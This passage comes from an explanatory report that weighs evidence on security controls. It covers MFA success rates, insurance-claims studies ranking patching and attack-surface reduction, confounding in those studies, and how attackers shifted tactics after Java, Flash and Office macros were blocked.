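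In medicine, a dose-response relationship means that the effect changes step by step with the dose, which makes chance or a hidden third cause a less likely explanation. Here the dose is the attacker's effort. Text-message codes let through 0% of bots, 4% of phishers and 24% of targeted attackers, while phone prompts let through 0%, 1% and 10%. Asking users to recall their phone number does not fit the pattern, because phishers can ask victims for the number on a phishing page.

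A phisher can build a fake login page that passes whatever the victim types to the real site, including a login code that hasn't expired. Text-message codes can stay valid for hours or even days. A phone prompt shows what kind of device is trying to log in and from where, so the victim has a chance to notice the attack. A security key checks the website's address, so it won't work on a fake page. MFA that works this way is called phishing-resistant. This check is a better reason to trust keys than the 100% figures, which rest on very few cases.

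Some details of the method make the protection look better than it was. The researchers counted a challenge as stopped if the attacker skipped it to try another kind, and targeted attackers skipped 43% of phone prompts but only 12% of text-message codes. Excluding skipped challenges raises the attackers' success rate from 10% to about 18% for prompts and from 24% to about 27% for text-message codes, which makes the gap between the two much smaller. The rates also apply to single challenges, and a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt on a text-message code had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Successful targeted attacks in the data took between one and nine challenges.

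The 100% block rate may understate the bots' abilities, because some were probably only checking whether passwords worked. Google chose each challenge, usually the strongest one it could expect the account's owner to pass, so owners whose accounts were protected by prompts may have differed from those protected by text-message codes. Neither problem is likely to account for the whole drop from 100% to 76%.

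### Turning MFA on for everyone

When a provider turns on MFA for its users, who gets it no longer depends on how cautious each user is. Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* announced a plan to enrol another 150 million users in two-step login by the end of 2021 and to make it compulsory for two million YouTube creators. In February 2022, *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that compromises among these users had fallen by half.

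This is a before-and-after comparison, and Google published no figures for similar users it had not yet enrolled. In Dark Reading's *Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change*, Kim, who directed account security at Google, said that the figure was not a "success rate" and that the early groups may have been more careful users than average. Google had chosen people whose phones could receive prompts, according to Tom's Guide's *Two-factor authentication works*.

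Google's 50% fall measures only the extra benefit of challenging logins more often, whereas Microsoft's 99% compares MFA with no MFA. Google was already challenging suspicious logins, and in 2018 its system stopped 92% of phishing attacks. If two-step login halves the remaining 8%, the two together stop 96%.

From October 2019, Microsoft also gave every new tenant (an organisation's own area within its cloud service) a default set of basic protections that included MFA and blocked old login methods. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reported that the 30 million organisations with these defaults had 80% less compromise than tenants overall. New tenants are probably smaller and less attractive to attackers than old ones, which would exaggerate the benefit, but the overall population includes the protected tenants, which would understate it. A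 fairer test would compare organisations that joined shortly before October 2019 with those that joined shortly after, since they should differ in little except the default.

Compulsory MFA for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, could provide another test. Microsoft began requiring MFA in October 2024 for anyone logging in to the main management websites and finished that phase in March 2025, according to Neowin's *Phase 2 of Azure mandatory MFA begins in October, Microsoft says* (2025). Microsoft justified the policy with the 99.2% figure from 2022 in *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*, which announced the next phase. Monthly counts of hijacked administrator accounts from before and after the change would be far more informative than that figure, because the requirement also applied to customers who had put off MFA.

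### Why companies with MFA look only slightly safer

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of their insurance claims. In its report, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, companies that required MFA for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data had about 31% fewer claims than companies that didn't. The risk of a claim was 1.44 times as high without this control as with it. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour point out that this was the smallest reduction for any control in the study and call the contrast with the account data puzzling.

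Part of the gap exists because the two measures count different things. MFA can prevent only claims that depend on a login. Daniel Woods of the insurer Coalition says in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* that about 60% of its incidents are payments that criminals trick staff into making. Many of these need no stolen password. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches. If MFA stopped all of those breaches and no others, breaches would fall by 39% and MFA would score 1.64. This ceiling is rough because Verizon's data are several years newer than Marsh McLennan's and cover a different population, but it shows that a score of 1.44 is compatible with MFA working very well on the attacks it addresses.

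### Accounts without MFA

A company also has many accounts, and an attacker may need only one. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts with the risks Meyer and colleagues estimated, and each account's risk is independent of the others. The table shows the chance that at least one account is compromised, depending on how many have MFA.

| Accounts with MFA | Expected compromised accounts | Chance of at least one |
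|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 66% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 44% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 16% |
| All | 0.1 | 8% |

At 90% coverage, MFA prevents nearly nine in ten account compromises but lowers the company's chance of having at least one by only about a third. Real compromises cluster in badly run organisations, and most hijacked accounts never lead to an insurance claim, so the table illustrates the effect but does not predict Marsh McLennan's score.

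Many companies use MFA on only some of their systems. Scott Stransky, who led the Marsh McLennan analysis, told Cybersecurity Dive that many do so "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA". Microsoft's data show gaps particularly among service accounts, which software uses to log in without a person present, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Login challenges can also inconvenience users. In Google's study, 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, though 97% got in soon afterwards. Complaints about inconvenience will tempt companies to allow exceptions, and Advanced delayed its own rollout partly because it feared such complaints.

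Newer insurance data support this explanation. Resilience's *What nearly five years of claims data reveals about manufacturing cyber risk* covers the insurer's manufacturing clients from March 2021 to February 2026. Misconfigured MFA accounted for about 26% of their losses, and having no MFA accounted for 8%. MFA counted as misconfigured if the company had not enforced it on every account or had left ways around it (Resilience (2026)).

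These figures do not mean that bad MFA is worse than none, because they are shares of losses and most companies now have MFA. If 90% of the insurer's clients had it, the 10% without it caused 8% of the losses, which is almost three times as much per company as misconfigured MFA cost the rest. The 26% for misconfigured MFA may also depend heavily on one case. Ransomware made up 12% of claims but 90% of losses, and the most expensive attack, by the BlackCat group, got in through misconfigured MFA. Woods reports that stolen logins combined with unenforced MFA caused roughly 40% to 60% of the serious incidents at Coalition.

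Misconfigured MFA rarely causes all the damage by itself. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report on its own defences, attributes the most serious failures to login gaps, unmanaged machines and inconsistent settings that attackers can combine. MFA on every account would not secure the unmanaged machines.

### Attackers who get past MFA

Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh McLennan's clients are large companies that attract more skilled attackers, who can, for example, take over a victim's phone number. Google's results make this plausible, but skill alone cannot explain a score of 1.44, because text-message codes stopped 76% of even targeted attacks. If MFA stopped 76% of the 39% of breaches that involve stolen credentials, total breaches would fall by 30%, for a score of about 1.42. The close match is partly luck, but it shows that MFA can stop most attackers and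 still produce the firm-level result.

In recent data, the importance of MFA bypass depends on whether one counts attempted or successful attacks. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. More than 97% of those attacks are automated password guessing, according to a summary by the security company SOCRadar. Methods designed to get around MFA, including fake login pages that relay codes, make up less than 3%. If MFA stopped all of the guessing and only two thirds of the rest, it would still stop 99% of attacks, but every successful attack would use one of the rarer methods. The 99% figure is therefore little reassurance to a company facing a determined attacker.

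One such method is to steal the session token, the small piece of data that keeps a user logged in, rather than attack the login. Attackers did this in several incidents in 2025, according to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*. In one, CitrixBleed 2, they exploited a software flaw, so patching was the relevant defence even though the attack ended in a hijacked account. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* recommends session controls and better device management alongside phishing-resistant MFA.

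Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which uses more recent Marsh McLennan claims data, found that companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with other kinds of MFA. This would be consistent with attackers getting past ordinary MFA only occasionally, but much of the difference might also come from generally better security teams. The same analysis links regular breach-response drills with a 13% lower likelihood of a serious incident, and much of that probably comes from better security teams, because drills do little to keep attackers out directly.

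### What yes-or-no answers hide

Marsh McLennan based its 2023 scores on yes-or-no answers. Most questions allowed only those answers, and it converted the rest, such as percentages picked from a menu, to yes or no. A company that forgot to protect one VPN account with MFA would probably answer yes, as would a company with no gaps. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of companies with complete MFA make a claim each year and 6% of those without it do. If half of the companies that answer yes have gaps that leave their risk at 6%, the yes group as a whole has a 4% risk. The score would then be 1.5, even though companies without complete MFA have three times the risk of those with it.

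The scores for the separate answers show that something besides MFA affected the results. Requiring MFA for remote access scored 1.25, but requiring it for administrator accounts scored 0.85 and for sensitive data 0.84. A score below one means that companies with the control had more claims than companies without it. Marsh McLennan interprets the administrator score as no discernible effect. If the difference is more than chance, a likely cause is that larger or more frequently attacked companies were more likely to have MFA on these systems. That would also make the combined score of 1.44 too low. The analysis could not correct for this because it tested each control separately.

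By 2025, asking companies whether they had MFA had lost most of its value, because 90% to 100% reported having it, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Of the three explanations, partial coverage has the most direct support, since insurers have traced losses to it. Vague answers would hide partial coverage, so these two explanations are hard to separate. Skilled attackers probably explain less of the average, but they matter more to the companies they target.

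The same reasoning applies to patching, where an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Closing a route has a large effect when it is closed completely, and a smaller one against attackers who take the time to look for gaps.

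## What insurance claims and breach records show about organisations

Insurers often know both what protections a company had and whether it later suffered a loss, so their claims files are one of the few ways to compare MFA with everything else a company could do. Before researchers had such files, advice on what to do first came mostly from experts, who do not agree. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) surveyed 30 security practitioners about 20 widely recommended controls in *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*. Most rated every control as effective or very effective. When they could each name up to three as the most effective, no control got more than seven votes.

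### From no answer to a ranking

Academic research offered no ranking either. Woods and Böhme reviewed it in 2021 and concluded that the evidence did not yet show which controls reduce harm. Three years later, Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* ranked controls by effectiveness. They had more evidence because they included reports by insurers, brokers and security companies, whereas academics had mostly relied on the few incidents that become public. They also accepted weaker proof, looking for controls that ranked near the top in several studies. The Atlantic Council still wrote in 2025 that policymakers cannot compare measures by how much they reduce harm.

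Woods and Seymour had three conditions for including a study. Its data had to come from real systems facing real attackers, which ruled out exercises like the one on four fictional firms. It had to test security controls, procedures or technologies. It also had to measure an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation, so a test of whether antivirus software recognises a certain virus did not count. They applied this last condition loosely and included several academic studies that counted infected devices or network abuse, which need not cause any loss.

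The 18 studies yielded 128 variables, each with a number describing its link to the outcome. Woods and Seymour could not average these numbers because the studies measured different things, so they compared how controls ranked within each study. A control's rank depends on which other controls the study tested. For example, MFA ranked last of eleven controls in Marsh McLennan's study, but the other ten were also measures that insurers consider essential.

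Woods and Seymour ranked reducing the attack surface first and prompt patching second. The attack surface is everything an attacker could reach and try to break into, such as remote-access services, web servers and old test machines. Companies can reduce it by closing services they don't need, replacing default settings with stricter ones and simplifying their systems. Woods and Seymour found little evidence for any particular type of security product, and concluded that how well a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one.

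### Marsh McLennan's scores

The largest effect in the ranking comes from Marsh McLennan's 2023 report, which is also the source of the MFA score of 1.44. Each score is the risk among companies without a control divided by the risk among companies with it. The claims are from the United States between November 2020 and November 2021, when 9.6% of companies had a claim or a notice. They include notices of events that caused no insured loss.

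Hardening, which means applying strict standard settings to every system, scored 5.58, far higher than any other measure. But 96% of companies said they did it, so the score depends on the other 4%. For the overall rate to be 9.6%, about 45% of companies without hardening must have had a claim or notice, compared with 8% of those with it. If the study covered 1,000 companies, only 40 were without hardening, and about 18 of those had a claim or notice. With numbers that small, chance could easily have moved the score anywhere between about four and seven.

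A high score for a rare weakness also says little about how many claims the control could still prevent. If f is the share of companies that already have a control and R is its score, and if the whole score reflects cause and effect, giving the control to everyone would reduce claims by

reduction = 1 − 1 / (f + (1 − f) × R)

The last column of the table applies this formula to Marsh McLennan's figures.

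| Control | Score (R) | Companies that have it (f) | Fall in claims if all had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce standard settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| A team or contractor that monitors alerts | 2.19 | 88% | 12% |
| Target of seven days to patch high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
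| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |
| Target of seven days to patch critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

The reductions overlap and cannot be added together, because companies with one control usually have others. Even so, hardening drops from first to fifth in the ranking, while managing administrator rights and patching quickly move to the top because most companies had done neither.

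If the two patching scores measured the effect of patching, the score for critical flaws should be higher than the score for high-severity ones, because critical flaws are more dangerous and patching them quickly should prevent more claims. Instead, it is lower. A likely explanation is that only 24% of companies aim to fix even high-severity flaws within a week, and those that do probably have unusually good security teams. The question was also about companies' target time for patching, not how long patching took.

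The hardening question has a similar weakness. It asked whether the company's tools enforce settings and reapply them, but not what the company exposes to the internet. A company that answered no may have little control over its machines in general. The score of 5.58 therefore supports the view that well-managed systems are safer, but it is poor evidence for closing internet-facing services, although Woods and Seymour count it towards reducing the attack surface.

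Marsh repeated the analysis in 2025. Hardening again came first, followed by endpoint detection and response (EDR), monitoring, staff training and incident planning. EDR is software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. Each additional 25% of computers with EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those steps compound, covering every computer is associated with a 34% lower likelihood than covering none. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), breaches were even less common where EDR could block attacks as well as report them. An association that strengthens with coverage is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between companies with and without EDR, although better-run companies probably also achieve higher coverage.

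Patching is missing from the top five in 2025, though Help Net Security reports that frequent patching was still linked with better outcomes, especially when automated. According to Risk & Insurance, the share of companies with a target for patching critical flaws had risen from 53% to 89%, and when nearly every company has a target, having one cannot distinguish safe companies from unsafe ones. In Verizon's data, organisations also took longer to fix known exploited flaws. Asking companies about their targets seems to have become a poor way to measure patching.

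### Slow patching and unsupported software

Outside scans avoid that problem because they show whether a flaw is still open. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes how Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's scans of thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with scans of others that had not. Patching speed was the second-strongest predictor of claims between November 2018 and June 2021. The strongest was Bitsight's overall security score, which includes patching speed. A similar study using data from SecurityScorecard, a Bitsight competitor, also ranked patching second, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that patching predicted claims better than any other technical measure it tested.

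The insurer Coalition scans its own customers and found that those with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Customers running software that its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to claim, the largest effect in the study. The maker normally releases no more fixes for such software, so any new flaw stays exploitable until the owner replaces the program. This could explain part of the difference between the two figures. Old software is also a sign that nobody has looked after a system for years, and the same neglect probably extends to passwords and backups.

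Woods and Seymour suggest that public support, including CISA's KEV catalog, may partly explain why patching works so well. But CISA launched the catalog in November 2021, after the Bitsight study's claims had ended and in the same month that the data in Marsh McLennan's 2023 study ended, so those results reflect patching without the catalog.

### Services open to the internet

Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman tracked the networks of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue, and counted their open ports. A port is a numbered channel through which a machine accepts connections, and each open one leads to a program that an outsider can try to attack. Companies with more open ports showed more signs of compromise, such as machines in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal. The study observed machines directly instead of relying on questionnaires,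 but larger and more complicated companies have more ports to leave open.

Insurers have produced more specific results about particular products:

- Coalition's customers with internet-facing Fortinet devices were three times as likely to make a claim.
- Organisations running Pulse Secure, another remote-access product, were 2.6 times as likely to suffer ransomware in Bitsight's data.
- Among Coalition's customers with more than $100 million in revenue, those running Microsoft's Exchange email software on their own servers were 260% more likely to claim.
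- At-Bay, another insurer, recorded claims from 0.19% of customers with their own Exchange servers, 0.14% of those with Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those with Google's.

In At-Bay's data, companies with their own Exchange servers made claims 2.7 times as often as Google's customers, but the difference was only 12 claims per 10,000 companies. At-Bay's average claim rate was 0.12%, compared with 9.6% in Marsh McLennan's data, probably because At-Bay counted only claims that began with email, while Marsh McLennan counted many kinds of event among larger companies.

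The results for particular products fit what attackers are known to do. FortiOS has one of the highest shares of exploited flaws, and internet-facing services were the most common way in for the attackers Cisco Talos studied. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, cites Coalition's finding that 45% of ransomware claims in 2024 began at a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from outside, and 18% at remote desktop software. These shares do not show how risky each service is, because they also depend on how many companies use it, and most may have a VPN. If 90% of Coalition's customers had one, a 45% share of ransomware claims would be little evidence that VPNs are especially risky.

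### How much depends on size

Organisations become targets partly for reasons unrelated to their security. Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted claims better than any other factor. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues measured abuse, such as phishing sites, on the networks of companies that host many customers' websites on shared servers. The number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse between companies. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3% more.

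Security may still matter a lot, because the study measured the amount of abuse, which grows with the number of sites. Suppose one host has a million sites, of which 1% are abused, and another has 1,000 sites, of which 5% are abused. The large host has 10,000 abused sites and the small one has 50, so size accounts for nearly all of the difference, even though a site on the small host is five times as likely to be abused. Indicators of security measured from outside are also crude, and customers rather than the host control much of the software on a shared server.

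The finding weakens attack surface's place at the top of Woods and Seymour's ranking, because it is the strongest predictor partly because big companies have both more attack surface and more incidents. Woods and Seymour distinguish the attack surface that a company can reduce, such as needless open ports, from the part that comes with its size and business. Both parts predict incidents, but only the reducible part bears on whether a control works.

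### Could a hidden factor explain the ratios?

Marsh McLennan did not adjust its scores for company size or industry. In the same data, 18.8% of education organisations had a claim or notice, compared with 7.0% of manufacturers, and education lagged on several controls. The scores for those controls could therefore partly reflect other things that make schools and universities easy targets.

Woods and Böhme describe the underlying problem with a model in which researchers see a firm's security only through indicators. Improving an indicator does not necessarily improve the security itself. Patching speed may be partly an indicator of a competent team, in which case a company that only patched faster would gain less than the ratios imply.

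In the 1950s, during the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, statisticians worked out how strong a hidden factor must be to produce a given relative risk by itself. For a relative risk of R, the factor must be at least R times as common among organisations without a security control as among those with it, and must multiply the risk by at least R. If 80% of slow patchers and 20% of fast patchers had badly run IT departments, and this multiplied the risk of a claim by 4.3, slow patchers would have 2.19 times the claim risk of fast patchers even if patching prevented no claims.

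Conditions like these are quite possible, so confounding could explain the ratio for patching and could even more easily explain Coalition's ratio of 1.33 for a critical flaw. It is less likely to explain the result for the hardening score, because bad IT departments would have to be at least 5.58 times as common among the 4% of companies without hardening as among the rest, but that is also possible. In Microsoft's data, accounts without MFA were about 127 times as likely to be compromised as those with it, and no plausible difference in how careful administrators are would produce a gap that large.

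Comparisons of security spending and breaches can also mislead if they ignore which came first. Researchers found that US hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches, probably because many invested after a breach. Another study of hospitals separated spending before a breach from spending afterwards, and found that those that invested beforehand were less likely to have a later breach.

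### What the Israeli survey adds

Gandal and colleagues dealt with this timing problem by using as their instrument whether a firm had fully implemented earlier government guidance. For the riskiest firms, they estimated a fall from 80% to 42% with six easy precautions, which depends on a calculation readers can follow by hand. The six were a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection software, no unsupported software, and encryption.

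Among firms that had implemented the guidance, 42% had to handle an attack in the previous year, compared with 49% of the others. After adjustment for size, industry and use of cloud services, that seven-point gap shrinks to about six points. Firms that had implemented the guidance were also about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions. The method assumes that the whole six-point gap comes from those additional 15 firms in every hundred:

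effect of the six precautions = −0.058 / 0.154 = −0.38

The division turns a six-point difference into a 38-point one. If firms that follow guidance are safer for another reason, such as reacting faster to warnings, the division also magnifies that advantage more than sixfold. Gandal and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger than their estimate, because some firms may have adopted the guidance only after an attack, which would make the guidance look less useful.

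The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 22 points, so the usual 95% range runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about five. The p-value is 0.09, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05 unless one assumes beforehand that precautions cannot increase incidents. In a second calculation, which covers all 20 precautions, having 18 instead of 13 also lowered the estimated probability of an incident, from 81% to 58% for similar firms. This does little to confirm the first result because both calculations use the same firms and the same instrument.

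The Israeli study is still valuable because its weaknesses differ from those of the insurance studies. A state statistics bureau collected the data, 81% of the chosen firms answered, and they were not answering as part of an insurance application. The study can't be used to rank controls, though, because the researchers drew no conclusions about individual ones.

### Who buys insurance, and who publishes the results

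Insured companies are not a random sample. The Geneva Association summarises work by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen on US clients of one of the largest insurance brokers between 2019 and 2022. Companies with past incidents or poor security scores from outside assessments were more likely to buy cover. Whether a company obtained cover depended on its answers to a security questionnaire, while its size and outside score made no significant difference. Ning found no evidence that companies became riskier after buying insurance.

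Applicants have a reason to answer insurers' questions generously because their cover depends on the answers, and companies that wrongly claim to have a control make it look less effective than it is. Insurers also turn applicants away. Allianz, for example, refused to insure an airport that lacked MFA for remote access and had weak backups. A company that gets insurance without MFA has therefore probably reassured its insurer with other strengths. Comparing it with companies that have MFA would also make MFA look less effective. Since the biases in claims data do not all favour the controls, a control's true effect could be above or below its score.

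Outside scans cover less of the network but give better information about the part they cover, which partly explains why ports and patches rank high. They do show what an attacker sees before getting in. Rating companies also sometimes revise scores after an incident, according to the Geneva Association. In a study that used revised scores, some scores would be low because of the incident but would appear to have predicted it.

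The publishers of these studies also have something to sell. Bitsight sells the scores that its study found predictive, and Marsh McLennan advises companies on the controls it ranks. Woods and Seymour's review declares no conflict of interest, but the Geneva Association's report names them as contributors from Coalition, whose claims study is one of the 18 they reviewed. They raise the issue of commercial bias themselves and point out that a company's own IT staff can carry out the top-ranked measures with free public guidance, a result that an industry promoting its products would have had little reason to produce. This is a fair point about patching and open ports, but less so about EDR and monitoring, which are large markets.

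### Why repeated results count for something

The best reply to these doubts is that the same few measures rank near the top in studies that use different methods. Five industry studies link claims to slow patching or slow targets for patching, and an academic study of different data links open ports to signs of compromise. Woods and Seymour also argue that correlations deserve more trust when the mechanism is known. For patching it is known, because an attacker cannot use a flaw that a patch has removed.

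The five studies are not fully independent, because their claims come from only three sources: Marsh McLennan, Gallagher Re and Coalition. Marsh McLennan supplied the claims for three of the studies, its own and the ones with Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, so anything unusual about its clients would appear in all three. Estimates from the three sources agree on the direction of the effect, but their sizes cannot be compared.

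A patch closes one route, and how much this helps depends on how often attackers would have used that route and whether they would have found another. Patching and reducing exposure very probably lower an organisation's risk of loss, but the ratios of two or three are too uncertain to use as forecasts.

### What experiments add

An experimenter can decide who has a security control, which removes confounding. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players try to break into a purpose-built system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Control effectiveness* (Erola, Axon and colleagues, 2021) used this format to study security controls, partly because insurers need to judge how much risk remains after an organisation has put its controls in place.

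The difference from claims data is easiest to see as a product:

chance of compromise = chance of an attack × chance that the attack succeeds

Claims depend on both how often a company is attacked and how often those attacks succeed, so a rich company with good defences can have as many claims as a poor company with bad ones. An exercise isolates the chance of success by ensuring that every system is attacked. It may understate how much a control helps against ordinary criminals, who can give up and go elsewhere, because players have every reason to keep trying. This makes an exercise a closer match to a persistent attacker who wants one particular victim.

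Randomised trials in real organisations are rarer, but one can be used to check Marsh McLennan's scores. In Marsh McLennan's data, companies that ran no simulated phishing had 1.76 times the claim risk of companies that did. In the UC San Diego trial, training did little to stop hospital employees from falling for simulated phishing. If that result holds elsewhere, most of the extra risk must come from other differences between companies that train their staff and companies that don't.

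A rough correction is to assume that the same hidden advantage inflates every score by a factor of 1.76, and to divide each score by that number. Hardening then falls from 5.58 to about 3.2, managing administrator rights from 2.92 to 1.7, and patching high-severity flaws from 2.19 to 1.2. The inflation surely varies between controls. The hospital trial also measured clicks, whereas simulated phishing might reduce claims by teaching staff to report suspicious emails. Still, the correction suggests that scores below about two may reflect little or no real effect.

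The UBC Sauder trial instead tested whether firms act on information about their own security, and they acted on only some of it. Insurers now routinely send similar warnings. In March 2024, for example, several told customers about a flaw in Citrix software and how to patch it. The Geneva Association notes that such a warning is useless to a small business without the staff to act on it, which might also explain some of the trial's mixed results.

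An insurer could use these warnings to run a much better test of patching. It would warn every customer about a dangerous flaw, then choose at random which customers also get a phone call and hands-on help. The helped group should patch faster, and because the groups were chosen at random, comparing their later claims would show how much difference faster patching makes.

The obstacle is the number of customers a trial would need. If 1% of customers claim each year and the help prevented a quarter of those claims, the trial would need about 22,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the help persuaded only one customer in five to patch sooner, the difference would be a fifth as large and the trial would need about 25 times as many customers. Counting all intrusions that the insurer's specialists confirm, including those that never lead to a claim, would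 raise the 1% rate and allow a smaller trial.

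## Where attackers go when a route is closed

An organisation that closes a route can have far fewer compromises even if the attackers only move to other victims and total compromises stay level. Insurance files and account logs mostly measure this gain to the organisation.

### Calculating the net reduction

The effect of closing a route on total compromises is

net reduction = share of attacks using the route × effectiveness of the closure × (1 − displacement rate)

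The displacement rate is the share of blocked attacks that end in a compromise by some other means. Exploited flaws were the most common route in Verizon's latest data, starting 31% of breaches. If faster patching stopped 90% of those and the displacement rate were 50%, total breaches would fall by about 14% (0.31 × 0.9 × 0.5).

The displacement rate depends on whether it covers one organisation or the whole economy. Suppose that of every ten blocked attackers, two find another way into the same organisation, three compromise a different one and five give up. The displacement rate is then 20% for the organisation and 50% for the economy. The organisation's compromises fall by 22% (0.31 × 0.9 × 0.8), while the economy's fall by 14% (0.31 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the five who gave up had instead compromised other organisations, the first organisation's compromises would still fall by 22%, but the economy's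 would not fall at all.

The rate can also be above one or below zero. If blocked attackers find a more profitable route, each blocked attack may lead to more than one compromise elsewhere, and the closure does net harm. If a closure makes a whole line of crime unprofitable, the rate is negative because people who never closed the route are also attacked less.

The displacement rate can't be calculated from incident records, so the best substitute is a case in which someone closed a route for many people at once and others counted attacks before and after. The counts should cover the closed route, the alternative routes and total compromises, but total compromises are nearly always missing.

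### Exploit kits after Java and Flash

An exploit kit is software that criminals place behind a web page or advertisement. It tests each visitor's browser for known flaws and uses any it finds to install malware, often without the visitor clicking anything. Kits relied heavily on flaws in browser plug-ins such as Java and Flash, which ran animations, video and small programs inside web pages.

Attackers first moved to another plug-in, Flash, after browser makers began blocking outdated versions of Java. Flash files made up at least 93.3% of the threats detected on malicious web pages in every quarter of 2015, and 99.2% that autumn, according to Microsoft (2016). These shares do not show whether the number of attacks fell.

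Websites then abandoned Flash as well. About 80% of web users met a page with Flash content each day in late 2014, and about 17% did by July 2017, according to one measure cited by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. Exploit kit attacks declined steeply over the same period. The security company Trend Micro counted 27 million in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017). The email security vendor Proofpoint reports in *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* (2017) that kit activity fell 94% between January and May 2016 and was still at roughly a tenth of its old level a year later.

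Arrests are the main rival explanation for the fall in exploit kit activity. Angler, the leading kit, almost vanished in June 2016, around the time Russian police arrested 50 people thought to be connected with it. Proofpoint accepts that this mattered but argues that when one criminal supplier disappears, others normally take over its customers, and the rival kits grew only moderately. It gives more weight to the shortage of usable flaws. By May 2017, no major kit had added a newly patched flaw for a year, so any computer updated in that time was safe from the commercial kits. Proofpoint also dates most of the fall to before June 2016, which would be too early for the arrests to explain it alone.

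Attackers turned to email. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2017) found malware in one of every 131 emails in 2016, up from one in 220 the year before. Symantec's ransomware detections rose by 36% while its exploit kit detections fell by 60%, and Symantec concluded that attackers had changed tactics rather than become less active. Many of the emails carried documents with macros, small programs that run inside Microsoft Office files. In a later collection of malware from company networks, *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) counted 1,370 malicious documents and 158 samples linked to a known vulnerability.

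This is good evidence that attackers moved, but it doesn't measure total compromise. Symantec counted malware that its products detected, much of which never infected anyone. Ransomware was also growing for other reasons. The average demand rose from $294 to $1,077 in a year, which would have attracted criminals even if the kits had kept working.

Attackers' move from exploit kits to malicious documents may still have helped defenders. A kit could infect someone who only visited a page, whereas a malicious document needs a person to open it and usually to approve the macro. People who never updated their computers probably benefited too, since they met far fewer kits once the market had shrunk. Malwarebytes' *Exploit kits* (2019) found some kits still active three years later, using old flaws.

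### Blocking macros in files from the internet

Microsoft closed part of the email route in 2022, when Office stopped running macros in documents that carry the "mark of the web", a label Windows attaches to files from the internet. Microsoft had announced the change for an older type of Excel macro in October 2021 and for the common type, VBA, in February 2022. A determined user could still save the file and remove the label.

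Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that malicious attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 to just over 21 in the same period, according to Computer Weekly. Much of the fall came before Microsoft finished introducing its default block on macros in July, so some attackers apparently acted on the announcement.

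Attackers first got around the block by putting the document inside a container file, such as a disk image (ISO) or a compressed archive. Windows labelled the container but not the document inside it, so the macro could still run if the user approved it. Other containers held no macro, only a Windows shortcut that started the malware when clicked. Campaigns using containers or shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the period. NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cyber security centre, described the same shift that June and attributed it to the change in Office.

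Microsoft fixed the labelling problem for ISO files in November 2022, and attackers moved again. According to later Proofpoint data summarised in CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023), ISO files declined after the fix, shortcut files had already peaked by September, and malicious PDFs spread from December. Early in 2023 criminals also began using files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Adventures of Malicious OneNote Attachments in Cortex XDR Land* (2023). One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried up to six different methods in a single month. Macros barely appeared in 2023.

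Environmental criminologists call this adaptation. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) uses the term for offenders who learn of a measure and change their technique to commit the same crime. It uses "displacement" for crime that moves to another place, time, target, method or offender. The two overlap when only the method changes, but the distinction is useful. The macro gangs were still emailing malicious files to the same kinds of people, so a defence against any malicious attachment would have covered most of what they tried.

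The percentages do not show how much of the lost activity the new methods replaced. Attackers ran about 48 fewer VBA campaigns. If they had run ten container and shortcut campaigns in October 2021, a 175% rise would add about 17 and replace roughly a third of the loss. If they had run 27, the same rise would replace all of it. Campaign counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims, because one campaign may send a few hundred messages and another several million.

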